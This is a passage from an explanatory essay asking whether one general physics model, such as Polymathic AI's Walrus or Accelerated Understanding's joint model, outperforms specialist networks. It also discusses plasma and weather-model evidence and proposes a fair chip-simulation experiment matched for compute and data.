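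The company could settle this for its own model by training it up to some resolution and comparing its predictions with trusted solver runs on grids two, four and eight times finer. It should report the errors for broad patterns and fine detail separately. It should also compare the model with a very simple baseline that smoothly interpolates between the model's own coarse-grid predictions. If the model's fine-grid predictions are no better than this baseline, the extra trillions of data points add computing time without improving accuracy.

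### Does one general model beat specialists?

The physics-first view also depends on a network getting better at one kind of physics by learning others.

#### Walrus

The best-known public attempt is Walrus, which Polymathic AI released in 2025 and trained on the Well, its collection of simulations. The Well covers 19 scenarios, such as merging neutron stars, sound waves and shifting layers in the atmosphere. Tompa, in *Building an AI That Understands the Universe*, writes that these span 63 "different fields of science". This is probably a misunderstanding. Physicists use "field" for any quantity that has a value at every point, and the Simons Foundation's earlier article describes the data as quantities such as density, velocity and pressure. Walrus is therefore a model of fluids and things that behave like them. It is much broader than a weather model, but it has not been used to test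 whether a network can learn about electronics from fluids.

Walrus is a transformer, so a general physics model doesn't have to be a neural operator. Its developers reported that it beat earlier general physics models on both short and long predictions. Tompa also writes that Walrus predicts further ahead and runs more efficiently than earlier models, and credits both its design and its varied data. The new design could have produced much of the improvement even with less varied data. The comparison with other general models also doesn't show whether a specialist model of the same size, trained on one scenario with the same amount of computing, would do better.

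Michael McCabe, who led the work on Walrus, told the Simons Foundation that some scientists have data that don't fit a known class, or no time to try every possible model. He argues that a ready-made general model could help them even if an expert could build a slightly better one. Liam Parker, one of the group's researchers, says that combining disciplines can improve predictions where data are scarce.

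Polymathic AI has so far built a new model for each broad family of problems, though it evidently expects learning to carry over within a family. Its astronomy model, AION-1, was trained on more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars, and the group is developing others for the surface of the Sun and for biological molecules.

#### The company's claim

Accelerated Understanding claims that its joint model beats separate models of the same size. According to Summify, the founders deliberately chose areas of physics that look different from each other. They have not published how much training each model received.

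The amount of training data could decide the result, even if the models are the same size. Suppose the company has 1,000 simulations each of chips, energy equipment and aircraft. The joint model trains on all 3,000, while the chip specialist trains on 1,000. If the joint model then predicts chips better, it may have learned something useful from aircraft, or it may simply have trained on three times as much data. A chip maker would want to know whether the 2,000 other simulations helped more than 2,000 extra chip simulations would have.

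The plasma study offers a small published result in the founders' favour. Gopakumar and colleagues compared one network that jointly predicted density, temperature and electric potential with a separate network for each. The joint network had about as many parameters as the separate ones combined, took about as long to train and made much smaller errors. But unlike chips and aircraft, these quantities belong to the same plasma and affect each other, so a network given only one of them lacked necessary information.

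Anandkumar's most successful network, FourCastNet 3, is evidence for specialist models rather than general ones. Its designers built in the shape of the Earth by using spherical harmonics, the natural wave patterns on a sphere, instead of ordinary waves on a flat grid. According to Latent Space, weather models on a flat grid soon become unstable, while the spherical version keeps running much longer. Bonev and colleagues report realistic forecasts up to 60 days ahead. A general model would have to learn what these designers put in by hand, or include separate components for spheres, pipes and chips.

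The three earlier applications also show that a general model would save the most where training examples are few and hard to produce, as in fusion. The plasma training data took 525,000 core-hours to generate. If a general model had needed only a tenth as many examples, it would have saved more than 470,000 core-hours. For the catheter, it could have saved at most half an hour, because the specialist model needed only that long for data and training. Weather forecasters also have less to gain, since they already have decades of data.

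A suitable experiment would use chips, because manufacturers can supply both simulations and measurements. The company would train one network on chips alone and another on several other kinds of physics first, then on chips. Both would be the same size and use the same total amount of computing. The company would repeat the comparison with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chip examples, and test both networks on layouts from a manufacturer that had supplied none of the examples. If the general network were more accurate even with 10,000 examples, the physics-first view would have strong support. If it were more accurate only with 10 or 100, a general model would still be useful for new or poorly measured problems, but large chip makers would do better to train their own models.
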